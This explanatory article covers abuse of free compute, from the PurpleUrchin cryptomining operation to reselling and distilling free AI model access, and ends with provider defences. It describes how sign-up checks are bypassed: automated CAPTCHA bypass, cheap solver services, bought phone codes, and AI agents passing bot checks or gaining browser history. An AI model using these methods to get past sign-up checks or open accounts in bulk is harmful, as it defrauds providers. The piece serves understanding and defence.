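Miners also targeted new services. CloudBees, which owns CodeShip, had already been through the 2021 wave when it launched another platform on November 1, in 2023 or earlier. People soon began mining with the free minutes, and CloudBees suspended free workloads while it added protections. The platform had just over 1,000 active users at the time. Small cloud companies outside CI have had the same problem. Leafcloud's *Why charge a deposit on a free cloud trial?* explains that people were opening large numbers of anonymous trial accounts to mine on its servers.

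### Has mining on free accounts declined?

The counts by Li and colleagues and by Trend Micro stop in 2021 and 2022, so they don't cover what has happened since. There are reasons to expect a decline. Several of the easiest targets are no longer free. SourceHut now charges for its CI service, and Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, citing fraud and abuse, according to Slashdot's *Heroku Announces Plans To Eliminate Free Plans, Blaming 'Fraud and Abuse'*. Other companies require more from new users than they did in 2014, when an email address was usually enough.

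A provider that gets rid of its miners may only be sending them elsewhere, though. After its changes, Travis CI was confident that it had the abuse "under control", but a few months later The Record found miners at ten services. Heroku's team suspected that its own miner had moved to another company's service. Showing a real decline would require figures from many providers over the same period.

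GitLab, at least, still prepares for miners. Its *Instance Resiliency*, which the company last reviewed in April 2025, describes the attacks of early 2021 and sets out plans to detect abuse of GitLab's CI service sooner. In July 2026, GitLab's staff handbook still listed mining as the first example of CI abuse. This is weak evidence of how common mining is now, since a company has little reason to delete a rule just because fewer people break it.

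Miners also still have a motive to use free accounts. LayerCI argued in 2021 that free tiers could survive in the long run only if cryptocurrencies stopped rewarding computation, and it was encouraged that Ethereum, the second-largest, planned to do so. But the miners that Li and colleagues traced preferred Monero, which still rewards work that an ordinary processor can do.

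## How did the PurpleUrchin operation work, and what did it earn?

Researchers know most miners on free accounts only from a wallet or pool address in a log file, but they obtained much of PurpleUrchin's own software. The security company Sysdig discovered the operation in 2022, when its scanning system flagged an oddly named package on Docker Hub, a public library of software containers. A container bundles a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any machine. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) described more than 130 of these packages and named the operation. In January 2023 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of more than 250 GB of the operation's data, including access logs. Unit 42 calls the group behind it Automated Libra.

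### From sign-up form to coin exchange

The group automated nearly every step and put each one in its own container. If a provider blocked one part, the group could replace it and leave the rest running.

First, a program registered accounts by filling in the sign-up form, getting past the test meant to stop automated sign-ups (GitHub's test had a weakness) and retrieving the confirmation email. It then created an access key, which lets software use an account without a person logging in, and a control server saved the key and username in a file.

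Another program went through this list and used each account to start CI jobs that downloaded and ran the mining container. In one version that Unit 42 examined, the instructions for a GitHub account contained 64 jobs. If all 64 ran at once, they would use up the 2,000 free minutes in about half an hour. GitHub limits how many jobs can run at the same time, so it would have taken longer, but the accounts clearly weren't meant to last. Morin found that the group created and used each repository within a day or two. The group also had accounts at Heroku and at Buddy, another CI service, and scripts for two more, CircleCI and Semaphore.

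Most of the miners got their work from the group's own relay, which communicated with the mining pools and kept track of the wallets. This hid the pool and wallet addresses that Li and colleagues had searched for, so their method would have missed much of the operation. But the group's script for Semaphore connected directly to a pool and included the wallet address.

The last step was selling the coins. Other containers traded them automatically on several exchanges, and a private web page showed the group which miners were running and what its wallets held. Unit 42 counted more than 40 wallets and seven currencies or tokens.

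PurpleUrchin mined obscure currencies such as Tidecoin, Yenten and Sugarchain. Morin was puzzled by the choice, because the coins were worth so little, and suggested that their mining software was easier to hide than the usual program for Monero. Small currencies also limit what a miner can earn. Even a miner who wins every reward gets only the coins issued that day, and selling many of them at once lowers the price.

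William Gamazo of Unit 42 said in Dark Reading's *PurpleUrchin Gang Embraces DevOps in Massive Cloud Malware Campaign* that the group didn't seem very sophisticated but was very effective at getting past GitHub's check, mostly using publicly available tools.

### How many accounts were there?

Sysdig found more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. Unit 42, which had more of the group's data, found over 130,000, of which 100,723 were on Heroku. The remaining 30,000 or so were on GitHub, the hosting company Togglebox and other services.

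Two other published figures are probably mistakes. Tech Newsday's *Hackers exploit GitHub, Heroku and Buddy services to mine crypto* (2022) reported 300 GitHub accounts instead of 30. Vumetric's *Hackers use CAPTCHA bypass to make 20K GitHub accounts in a month* (2023) seems to use the same number, since it gives Sysdig's total as 3,200, the sum of 300, 2,000 and 900. But Morin wrote "more than 30" and listed about 40 usernames. The second figure is Dark Reading's total of 180,000, which it attributes to Unit 42, although Unit 42's own report gives 130,000 three times.

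Unit 42 says the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak in November 2022, but elsewhere in the same report it calls this rate an average. It can't have been the average for the whole month, because even three a minute would make about 130,000 accounts in 30 days, as many as Unit 42 found on all services over three years. Vumetric reports 20,000 GitHub accounts for one month, which the group could have opened in three to five days at the peak rate.

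Sysdig had exposed the operation on October 25, before the peak. The end of Heroku's free plans that November may have pushed the group towards GitHub, though Unit 42 doesn't make that connection.

The operation's start date is less clear. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, but also said, with medium confidence, that operations started in early 2020. The miner that Heroku's abuse team was chasing in 2020 worked in a similar way but mined Monero, and neither Sysdig nor Unit 42 links it to PurpleUrchin.

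### Two cents an account

Morin estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and cost the other services $7 to $10. The group would have needed several thousand free accounts to earn $137, using machine time that would have cost a paying customer about $103,000.

The $15 is close to GitHub's list price. GitHub charged $0.008 a minute for its cheapest Linux machine in 2024, and the rest of the estimate assumes the price was the same in 2022.

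| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List-price value of one account's free minutes | 2,000 × $0.008 | $16 a month |
| Machine time needed to earn $137 | $103,000 ÷ $0.008 | 12.9 million minutes |
| Accounts needed, each used for one month | 12.9 million ÷ 2,000 | About 6,400 |
| Earnings per account | $137 ÷ 6,400 | About 2 cents a month |
| Earnings per dollar of machine time | $137 ÷ $103,000 | About 0.13 cents |

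The group doesn't pay the $103,000, and nobody would rent machines on these terms. If the group opens *N* accounts, earns *e* from each, spends *c* on opening each one, and has fixed costs of *F* for writing the software and running the control server, its profit is *N*(*e* − *c*) − *F*, which doesn't include the price of the machine time. With *e* at two cents, the operation can make a profit only if *c* is below two cents, which rules out having a person open each account by hand. A program can stay below that limit, and at four accounts a minute it would open the 6,400 accounts in about 27 hours unattended.

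Even the 20,000 GitHub accounts of the busiest month would have earned only about $425 at this rate. Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking* reports that Sysdig's researchers thought the group was unlikely to be earning much and wasn't a huge burden on the providers. For comparison, 12.9 million minutes is about 0.1% of the free minutes that public projects used on GitHub in 2025.

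### How good is the estimate?

Morin also wrote that mining one Monero this way would cost a provider more than $100,000, so the $137 was probably the price of one Monero at the time. If so, the calculation is for a coin that PurpleUrchin doesn't seem to have been mining. Sysdig may have used Monero as a reference because the prices of tiny cryptocurrencies are hard to establish, but the real return could have been higher or lower. Neither Sysdig nor Unit 42 published the group's actual income, although the group's own web page was built to track it.

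The $103,000 is what the minutes were worth at list price, not what GitHub lost. At the $0.006 a minute in GitHub's *Actions runner pricing*, they would be worth about $77,000.

List prices also differ a lot between providers. Three weeks after the PurpleUrchin report, Sysdig published a similar estimate for TeamTNT, a criminal operation that mined Monero on machines it had broken into. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Lang (2022) put the cost of mining one Monero on a rented Amazon machine at about $11,000, roughly a ninth of the GitHub figure. Using coin prices from around April 2022, Lang calculated that TeamTNT made $1 for every $53 its victims were billed, but warned that the ratio would change with coin prices. With Monero at $137, it would be about $1 for every $80, compared with $1 for every $750 in the PurpleUrchin estimate. Some of that gap must reflect GitHub's prices, which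 cover a whole CI service and not just the machine.

A third problem is that the $15 is based on the 2,000-minute limit, which doesn't apply to public repositories. Sysdig's researchers could see some of the group's repositories appear and vanish, which suggests that at least some were public. An account with public repositories could have mined until GitHub closed it or the group moved on, so $15 a month would be too low. The return per dollar wouldn't change, because the extra minutes would raise earnings and machine time in proportion.

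Sysdig's figure for the return looks too low compared with the coins that Li and colleagues traced. The miners they studied made over $20,000 a month. At 0.13 cents on the dollar, that would take about $15 million of machine time a month, or more than 40,000 GitHub machines running nonstop. Li and colleagues found only 607 GitHub accounts, spread over eight years. The miners may have had better coin prices and faster machines, and their wallets may have received coins from other sources, but together these would have to make a very large difference. Sysdig's figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of how wasteful mining on CI machines can be than as a rate to apply to other miners.

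Even so, it is the only basis for a guess at PurpleUrchin's total. Suppose the group used each of its 130,000 accounts for one month, and all the accounts outside Heroku were on GitHub. By Sysdig's figures, the machine time would be worth $1.1 million to $1.4 million at list price, and the coins would have brought in less than $2,000. The group is unlikely to have kept such an elaborate system going for three years for so little, so the accounts probably lasted longer, the coins paid better, or both. Even at TeamTNT's rate of $1 in coins for every $53 of machine time, the same machine time would have earned only about $20,000 to $27,000. Mining turns very little of a machine's list price into money, and someone who resold free AI access could keep much more of it.

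### Running up a bill and leaving

The group didn't always stop when the free allowance ran out. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances and concluded that the group had opened them using false names and fake or possibly stolen cards. It calls the practice "Play and Run", which means using a provider's machines until the time or money on the account runs out, then abandoning the account and the bill.

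One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspects there were larger ones because it could see only part of the operation. At list price, $190 is worth about 12 free GitHub accounts, so an account with a card that passed the check was much more useful than one without. The group may also have left bills unpaid on machines it didn't use for mining. It appears to have reserved whole servers to host its monitoring pages, so it may have avoided paying some of its fixed costs too.

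This may not have happened much at GitHub. Unit 42 says each of the GitHub accounts left a bill unpaid, but under the billing rules GitHub published in 2024, an ordinary account had a default spending limit of zero, which blocked use beyond the free allowance. To run up a debt, the group would have had to add a card to each account and raise the limit, and Unit 42 doesn't describe either step. The unpaid bills probably came mostly from hosting companies that charge after use.

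Opening thousands of free accounts breaks the providers' terms, but the providers did offer that compute for free. With Play and Run, the group promised to pay and gave false details so that nobody could collect, which is fraud by most definitions. The group used the same software to open accounts for both methods and ran the same miners on them.

Neither practice had a victim who would quickly report it. TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials* reports that Morin thought the operation had grown unnoticed partly because it didn't break into anyone's account. Only the provider could notice, and it had to distinguish the group's accounts from those of ordinary free users.

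### Was it only about money?

Morin considered money the most probable motive but suggested three others. One was that the group was running a low-risk trial before mining more valuable coins, such as Monero or Bitcoin. Mining Bitcoin on ordinary processors makes little sense, but Monero would have been possible. Sysdig had medium confidence that the group was experimenting with different coins. Still, three years is a long time for a trial, and Unit 42 doesn't mention a change of coin in its later report.

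Another possibility was an attack on one of the small currencies. Anyone who controls more than half of a currency's mining power can decide which payments enter the shared record and can reverse recent ones. An attacker could sell coins, reverse the transfer, and keep both the coins and the money. Thousands of free machines might be enough to do this to a currency with few miners. The attacker still couldn't spend other people's coins, because each payment needs the owner's digital signature. Morin's claim that the attacker could approve arbitrary payments and perhaps steal millions of dollars therefore overstates the danger.

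The group's behaviour doesn't fit this plan well. It spread its machines over seven or eight currencies, whereas an attack would require concentrating them on one. It also built software to sell its coins on exchanges, as someone mining for income would. Sysdig didn't report that the group held a majority in any currency.

Finally, Morin suggested that the mining might be a decoy. In 2020 the hacking group APT32 ran miners on networks it was spying on, to draw attention away from the spying. But PurpleUrchin ran its miners on accounts it had opened itself, so it isn't obvious what they would have distracted anyone from. More plausibly, Nathaniel Quist of Unit 42 told Dark Reading that the group could have used the same accounts to guess passwords or host malicious files, and the attacks would have come from cloud companies that the victims trusted. Unit 42 doesn't report that the group did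 either.

### After January 2023

Unit 42's report appears to be the last public trace of the group. Neither Unit 42 nor Sysdig named a suspect or reported an arrest, and GitHub didn't respond to TechTarget's request for comment in October 2022. The group may have given up after losing Heroku, which had hosted more than three-quarters of its known accounts, or it may have carried on with new names and new containers. Sysdig found the operation through a package the group had left on a public site, and a more careful version would be much harder to find from outside.

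## Why has abuse moved from mining to AI access?

Mining turns free machine time into coins worth only a small fraction of that time's list price. People already pay for access to AI models, so anyone who gets it free can use it or sell it as it is. Resellers charge only a few per cent of the official price, but that still seems to be more than mining returns.

No published study tracks anyone from mining to AI access, so it isn't clear that the same people have moved, and mining may be as common as ever. But both kinds of abuse depend on opening accounts in bulk, and someone who can do that has an obvious reason to prefer accounts that come with AI.

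### Six cents on the dollar

*How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) gives the clearest price. It examines Chinese-language Telegram channels where sellers offer access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some of this access comes from free Amazon accounts for Kiro, a programming tool that includes a limited amount of Claude use. In November 2026, sellers typically charged six cents for Kiro-based access that would cost a dollar at Anthropic's own rates.

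By Sysdig's estimate, PurpleUrchin mined about 0.13 cents in coins for each dollar of machine time. The resale price of six cents is roughly 46 times that, but the PurpleUrchin estimate is probably too low for mining in general. Sysdig's figures for TeamTNT, which mined on machines it had broken into, give about 1.9 cents per dollar of machine time, and the resale price is only about three times as high.

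The free allowance on an AI account doesn't have to be large for this to matter. In Every's interview *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, described a company that spent $25 on model use for each free trial. If that usage would also cost $25 at list price, a reseller charging six cents on the dollar would take in $1.50, whereas a miner earned about two cents from a GitHub account with $16 of free minutes a month.

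Free AI access keeps more of its value because a free account gives much the same answers as a paid one, and a reseller only has to undercut the official price. Resellers can also use up the allowance quickly. Sands told Fortune that abusers use agents to burn through a trial's tokens in minutes, before anyone at the company can investigate (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking*).

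The buyer pays the six cents, but the person who created the account gets only part of it. For each dollar of free access, the creator earns six cents multiplied by the share of the price that reaches them and by the share of the free allowance that sells before the provider closes the account. If middlemen keep three-quarters of the price and half the allowance goes unsold, the creator earns 0.75 cents, which is nearly six times the PurpleUrchin figure but less than half of TeamTNT's. These shares are invented, and Dekker doesn't give real ones. The six cents and the mining figures are all before running costs, which creators and miners both have.

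The two percentages also have different bases. Sysdig measured mining against GitHub's price for machine time, while the resellers' figure is relative to Anthropic's price for tokens. Amazon sets its own terms for Kiro, so six per cent of Anthropic's rate could be a larger or smaller share of what a Kiro customer pays.

Counting only buyers' payments understates what reselling AI access can earn. A reseller who passes requests on to the model can read all of them, and ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* points out that the reseller can also sell them as training data for other models.

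### Other resale prices

Dekker's price isn't unusually low. Poison Claude, a reseller that advertises on underground forums, charges 5–15% of the official price per token. It says it does this by pooling accounts with free credits, such as the $100 that AWS gives new customers, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access*. At those rates, selling a full $100 credit would bring in $5 to $15.

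*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 resellers that give customers in China access to American models. *Free tokens for sale*, from the login software company Okta, reports smaller discounts.

| Offer | Price as a share of the official one | Where the access comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro access in the channels Dekker studied | 6% | Free Amazon accounts |
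| Poison Claude | 5–15% | Free credits, according to the seller |
| The ten cheapest resellers on Lenhard's list | 2–6% | Free trials, card fraud and other sources |
| Offers described by Okta | 10–30% of subscription prices | Partly fraudulent sign-ups |

A package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit cost 425 yuan. That is about 0.13 yuan for each dollar of use, or a little under two cents at about seven yuan to the dollar. Lenhard describes the price as about $0.13 of use per dollar spent, but this must be a mislabeling of the same figure, since it would mean that buyers paid more than the credit's face value.

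Access sells cheaply in China, even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially there, which might be expected to raise the price. The low prices suggest that resellers have plenty of accounts and compete hard. Buyers also get a worse product than the official one, because the reseller can see their prompts and a provider can close the accounts behind the service at any time.

### From account creator to buyer

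Dekker and Lenhard describe much the same supply chain. People who create accounts in bulk sell them to operators, who combine dozens or hundreds behind one interface. The operator's software sends each request to an account that still has allowance left, and switches to another when a provider blocks one. Resellers offer the combined access to the public as a single service. They send invoices, run customer-support groups and compete on price. In China people call these services relays or transfer stations.

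According to Lenhard, the buyers are mostly individual developers, small startups and software companies looking for cheap tokens. Some want to get around regional restrictions, and a few larger customers want to use a model's answers to train their own models. The divisions between operators aren't strict, since many both pool accounts and sell to the public.

The software that connects accounts to customers is often legitimate. A company might use the same programs to share its paid accounts among staff and track each team's use.

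The pools also include accounts from companies that build products on someone else's model. Buyers don't care whether they reach Claude through Anthropic or through a programming tool that uses it. But the tool's maker may have to pay the model's developer for every request, much as small cloud hosts had to pay Amazon for abused trials in 2014.

Even a customer-support chatbot can be a source of free AI if it will answer questions about anything. Lenhard used to work on a service that connects customers to AI models. People first opened accounts there in bulk for the free credits, then started exploiting the support chatbot.

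Dekker measured the market's growth by counting mentions of Kiro in the channels. In spring 2026 there were a few hundred mentions a month, and by the middle of the summer the monthly count had reached the tens of thousands. This shows that interest grew very fast, but the count doesn't measure sales, and a few sellers repeating the same advertisement could produce many of the mentions.

Two other reports give some indication of the market's size. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* says a configuration mistake at Poison Claude revealed nearly 900 active users. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants were reselling AI access, though they may not have been using free accounts.

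### Using it directly

Free AI access resells at a discount, but someone who uses it themselves saves the full price of any tokens they would otherwise have bought.

*How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (Vo, 2026) describes both kinds of abuse at ChatPRD, an AI product for people who plan software. Abusers collected free trials, resold discount codes and offered the product through relays. Some of the tokens went to making maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite, and someone connected a program that used the service around the clock. The abuse cost Vo tens of thousands of dollars in a year.

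In Stripe's April 2026 talk *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, Jacob Witt, a product manager at the AI programming tool company Cursor, said that people take any free AI use Cursor offers and repackage it. He suspected that many of the lesser-known productivity apps in app stores were reselling AI access obtained from another company's tool. Users of such an app would not know where its answers came from.

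### How common is it?

Most of the figures come from Stripe, which sells the fraud detector Radar to AI companies and so benefits when they worry about abuse. Stripe is in a good position to measure the problem, but its figures are hard to compare with one another.

Lin and Wang wrote in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (March 2026) that Stripe had detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials from November 2025 to February 2026. They don't say whether this compares February with November or the whole four months with an earlier period. The figure covers every kind of business on Stripe, although they say that AI companies account for much of the increase. They count a trial as abusive if it breaks common terms, for example because the user has signed up before. Stripe was also introducing a new detection model, so some of the increase may come from better detection rather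 than more abuse.

Sands gave lower figures for growth. She told Every that trial abuse had quadrupled in six months, and in May 2026 she told Fortune that it had more than doubled in six months, accelerating sharply in the last month. All three figures indicate that abuse was rising quickly, but they probably cover overlapping periods, so it is difficult to see how they could describe the same thing.

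Lin and Wang also report ten times more attempted abuse at AI startups with free trials, open sign-up and API access than at AI companies that sell to large businesses. They don't say whether this refers to the number of attempts or the rate per sign-up. Because anyone can register at the startups, they would see more attempts even if the proportion of dishonest users were the same at both kinds of company.

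The figure that people quote most often is for multi-account abuse. Stripe has published at least three versions of it.

| Date in 2026 | Share | What Stripe counted |
|---|---|---|
| March | 7.4% | AI companies' sign-ups implicated in suspected abuse |
| April | 14% | New accounts at AI companies suspected of abuse |
| May | More than one in six, or about 17% | Sign-ups at AI companies linked to abuse |

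The first figure comes from Stripe's study of fraud between November 2025 and February 2026, as Plushcap's *March 2026 Summaries* (2026) reports it. The second comes from Stripe's April talk, and the third from Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*.

Some of the rise from 7.4% to 17% may be real, since Stripe's other figures also show rapid growth, but changes in what Stripe counted could explain part of it. In its summary of the March study, the automatic news service Endigest describes people opening accounts to exploit free tiers and compute. Bakouch's definition includes reusing promotional coupons and spreading stolen-card activity across several accounts, so part of the 17% may have nothing to do with free compute. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* gives Stripe's figure as one in six *attempted*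 sign-ups. If rejected attempts count, one person who fails ten times adds ten to the total. The mix of companies may also have changed, because Stripe was starting to screen sign-ups during these months and the companies with the worst abuse had the most reason to use the service.

One in six is also a share of sign-ups rather than of people, and one person can open many accounts. In its April talk, Stripe described a user who had opened more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company without ever making a legitimate payment. If one person opens 100 accounts and 500 others open one each, a sixth of the sign-ups are abusive but only one person in 501 is an abuser.

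The cost to a company can still be high. At the firm with the $25 trials, only 4% of trial users went on to pay, so the firm spent $625 on model use for each paying customer it gained, before that customer brought in any revenue. Sands said the vast majority of the trial users were abusers.

Evidence from outside Stripe supports the general picture. Cyber Security News reported that Okta recorded more than 105,000 fraudulent attempts, from 251 internet addresses, to sign up for one AI video company's free trial. Okta sells protection against false sign-ups, so it isn't a neutral source either. The pattern also fitted people trying to get around regional restrictions, some of whom may have cared more about getting access than about getting it free. Vo's losses are much smaller, but she is a founder reporting her own costs.

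### Loopholes that users defend

Some free AI use comes from gaps in how a company charges. Cursor previously didn't bill customers for requests that ended in an error, because it assumed the errors were its own fault. Users discovered they could cancel a request near the end and keep the code without paying. This mattered little when a request ran for ten seconds and cost two or three cents. By 2026 a request could run for half an hour, and a single one could cost $100.

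Instructions for the trick spread on GitHub, and Cursor stopped it. Angry messages filled its forum for two days, and many were so convincing that Cursor nearly reversed its decision. Witt later concluded that bots had written them, because an honest customer would rarely have noticed the change. Since Cursor never charged for the cancelled requests, they wouldn't have counted toward a customer's spending limit.

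A similar argument broke out in October 2026 among users of OpenCode, an AI programming tool. *OpenCode User Hit with Hostile Backlash After Reporting Free AI Loophole* (Gooding, 2026) describes how a user was harassed after reporting a way to get free AI use. The harassment took place in a GitHub discussion that has since disappeared. The reaction suggests some people felt entitled to the free use, or at least didn't want to lose it.

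### Accounts for copying a model

Access to a model is also valuable to companies that want to build a competitor, because they can train a weaker model on the stronger one's answers. This is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling someone else's model takes a very large number of answers, and the owner may forbid it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude in this way through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with the model, or roughly 670 each. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

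Anthropic says the companies went through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. The sellers Dekker found openly advertise their access as suitable for distillation, and some buyers can also get records of other customers' use.

Anthropic doesn't say that the 24,000 accounts were free. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which suggests that somebody paid for at least some of the use. But Anthropic also says that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups, where free or cheaper access is common. The accounts were fraudulent because their owners broke Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions, which paying customers can also do. The 16 million exchanges therefore can't be used to measure free compute.

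Anthropic competes with the three companies and used the report to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. But OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security. Qian reported in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the White House warned in an April 2026 memo that Chinese organisations were copying American models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The practice seems to have continued, since Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among the activity the company disrupted up to August.

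### Free accounts and stolen ones

Resellers also use keys stolen from paying customers, a theft that security researchers call LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) reported that victims had received fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and described underground markets for the keys.

A relay can combine free trials with stolen keys and accounts opened with stolen cards, and buyers may see no difference. The price doesn't show which source was used for a particular request, so a low resale price is weak evidence that the access came from a free trial, unless someone has traced the accounts, as Dekker did with Kiro.

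## How do providers prevent abuse, and what does it cost honest users?

Miners and resellers constantly need new accounts, because each one comes with only a small allowance and providers keep closing them. Providers can make accounts harder to open by adding sign-up checks, make them less profitable by limiting what free accounts can do, or stop giving compute away.

An honest user usually opens one account and passes the checks once, while an abuser has to pass them thousands of times. A check that takes 30 cents' worth of effort can therefore make abuse unprofitable while hardly bothering most honest users. But some honest users can't pass a check at all, for example because they don't have a payment card.

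### Email addresses and puzzles

A confirmation email shows that whoever is signing up can open the mailbox. A second mailbox costs almost nothing, so Ragan and Salazar's software could open 1,000 trial accounts in 2014. The address can still help providers detect abuse. According to Lin and Wang, Stripe can tell whether an address's domain is new or belongs to a temporary mail service.

Providers often next check that the user is a person with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out certain pictures or sliding a piece into a gap. PurpleUrchin's software was already getting past GitHub's CAPTCHA in 2022, and abusers can also pay a service to solve the puzzles or have an AI model do it.

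Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services, which use software, hired people or both. The services charged $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 puzzles, or at most half a cent each. All seven passed Google's "I'm not a robot" test, which can include an image puzzle, in all 100 trials. A competing puzzle, hCaptcha, was harder to solve. Only two services offered to solve it, and one of them failed 42% of the time on the hard version.

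AI models have quickly become better at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every AI agent did far worse. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) later used 4,000 test puzzles of the same 20 types. Two people averaged 94.1% on them, and three commercial AI models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model began at 11.4%, largely because it rarely pressed the submit button, and reached 71.7% after training. An abuser's program doesn't need to match people if the site offers another puzzle after a failure, because a program that solves 69% of puzzles needs only about one and a half tries on average.

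*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results. The best model solved 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages but 62% of the harder versions. On eight types of puzzle, the test could also require the model's clicks and drags to fit its answer. With that requirement, the same model's score fell from 88% to 23.8%, and no model scored above 45%. How a visitor solves a puzzle therefore seems to be better evidence of whether the visitor is human than the answer is. But AI companies have since replaced the leading models in these studies, so current ones probably do better.

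Some AI products refuse to help. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, declined to fill in the login forms that Ousat and colleagues gave it, apparently because of its safety policy. But an abuser can use a different product. Honest users lose time on the puzzles and sometimes fail them. Even the two people in the test by Zhang and colleagues got about one puzzle in 17 wrong.

### Phone numbers

Many providers text a code to the user's phone to confirm that the user can receive messages at that number. Sellers will receive these codes for buyers, and researchers at Cambridge now track what they charge. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index of daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 online platforms.

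In the year to July 2025, a verification code cost on average $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

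An abuser's costs may or may not be trivial, depending on what the account earns. Sysdig estimated that a free GitHub account earned a cryptocurrency miner about two cents a month. A $25 AI trial would resell for about $1.50.

| What the abuser buys | Price | Left from 2 cents of mining | Left from $1.50 of resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solved puzzle, at the highest price | 0.5 cents | 1.5 cents | About $1.50 |
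| A code sent to a British number | 10 cents | Loss of 8 cents | $1.40 |
| A code sent to a US number | 26 cents | Loss of 24 cents | $1.24 |
| A code sent to a Japanese number | $4.93 | Loss of $4.91 | Loss of $3.43 |

A phone check would have stopped mining at that rate. At the better rate Sysdig estimated for TeamTNT, though, the GitHub account would earn about 30 cents, leaving a small profit after the cost of a US number. A phone check does little to stop the resale of AI access.

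A code doesn't always get the buyer an account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the kind of number. Cheap virtual numbers often carry data showing they belong to a business phone service, and many platforms reject them. Numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's. If a buyer had to pay for every failed attempt, a 21% success rate would raise the price of a US account from 26 cents to about $1.24. A provider can make its phone check much stronger by rejecting virtual numbers, but it will also turn away honest people who use them.

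The index mostly covers social networks, shops and apps, so the price of a cloud account may differ. The average for Amazon was $0.12, presumably for shopping accounts and not for AWS.

If a provider accepts phone numbers from every country, abusers can buy them wherever they are cheapest. The provider could refuse numbers from countries where they are cheap, but those include the US and Britain. Governments have more influence over the price. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to ban SIM farms, the large banks of SIM cards that many sellers rely on. A Russian law against registering accounts for other people led sellers to suspend Russian numbers that September, although sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

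### Payment cards and identity documents

A card check shows that the user has the details of a card that works at that moment. The card may belong to someone else, and a later charge may still fail. One card can open any number of accounts unless the provider compares cards across accounts. An abuser then needs a new card number each time, which virtual or stolen cards can supply.

GitLab introduced its card rule in May 2021. The following quarter, GitLab's *Add "Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse* reported that the rule had helped but that mining on the free tier was increasing again. Staff proposed storing some data about each card, without identifying its owner, so that they could find abusive accounts opened with the same card. This suggests that miners had been reusing cards and that GitLab had no good way to detect it.

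Identity documents should be harder to replace, since most people have only one or two. Google, Microsoft and AWS don't list one among their usual requirements for trial users, so there is little direct evidence of how well a document check would protect free compute. Phone prices offer some indirect evidence. A phone verification code costs about 19 times as much in Japan as in the US, partly because of Japan's identity rules and partly because its SIM cards are expensive. Document checks also have drawbacks that the other checks don't. The provider has to protect the copies it keeps, and someone who only wants to test a small program may well leave rather than upload a passport.

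### Risk scores

A provider can estimate how likely each user is to abuse the service and ask for more proof only when the risk is high, as GitLab now does with phone numbers and cards.

Some scores are based on the visitor's browser. Google's reCaptcha v3 shows no puzzle but gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and by default a site accepts scores above 0.5. Ousat and colleagues looked for four major anti-bot services on the front pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786 of them. reCaptcha v3 made up 67% of what they found. The seven paid solvers that had passed Google's older test every time passed v3 only 23% of the time on average, and three of them never passed.

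Browser scores have a different weakness. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, the scores depended heavily on the history of the browser and account. AI agents that had failed every time passed almost every time once they had an established history, and further attempts then added no measurable cost. An abuser who wants thousands of accounts may need more than one such history, and the tests didn't measure what that would cost. People who clear their browser data or have just bought a computer have little history, so these checks may score them as suspicious too.

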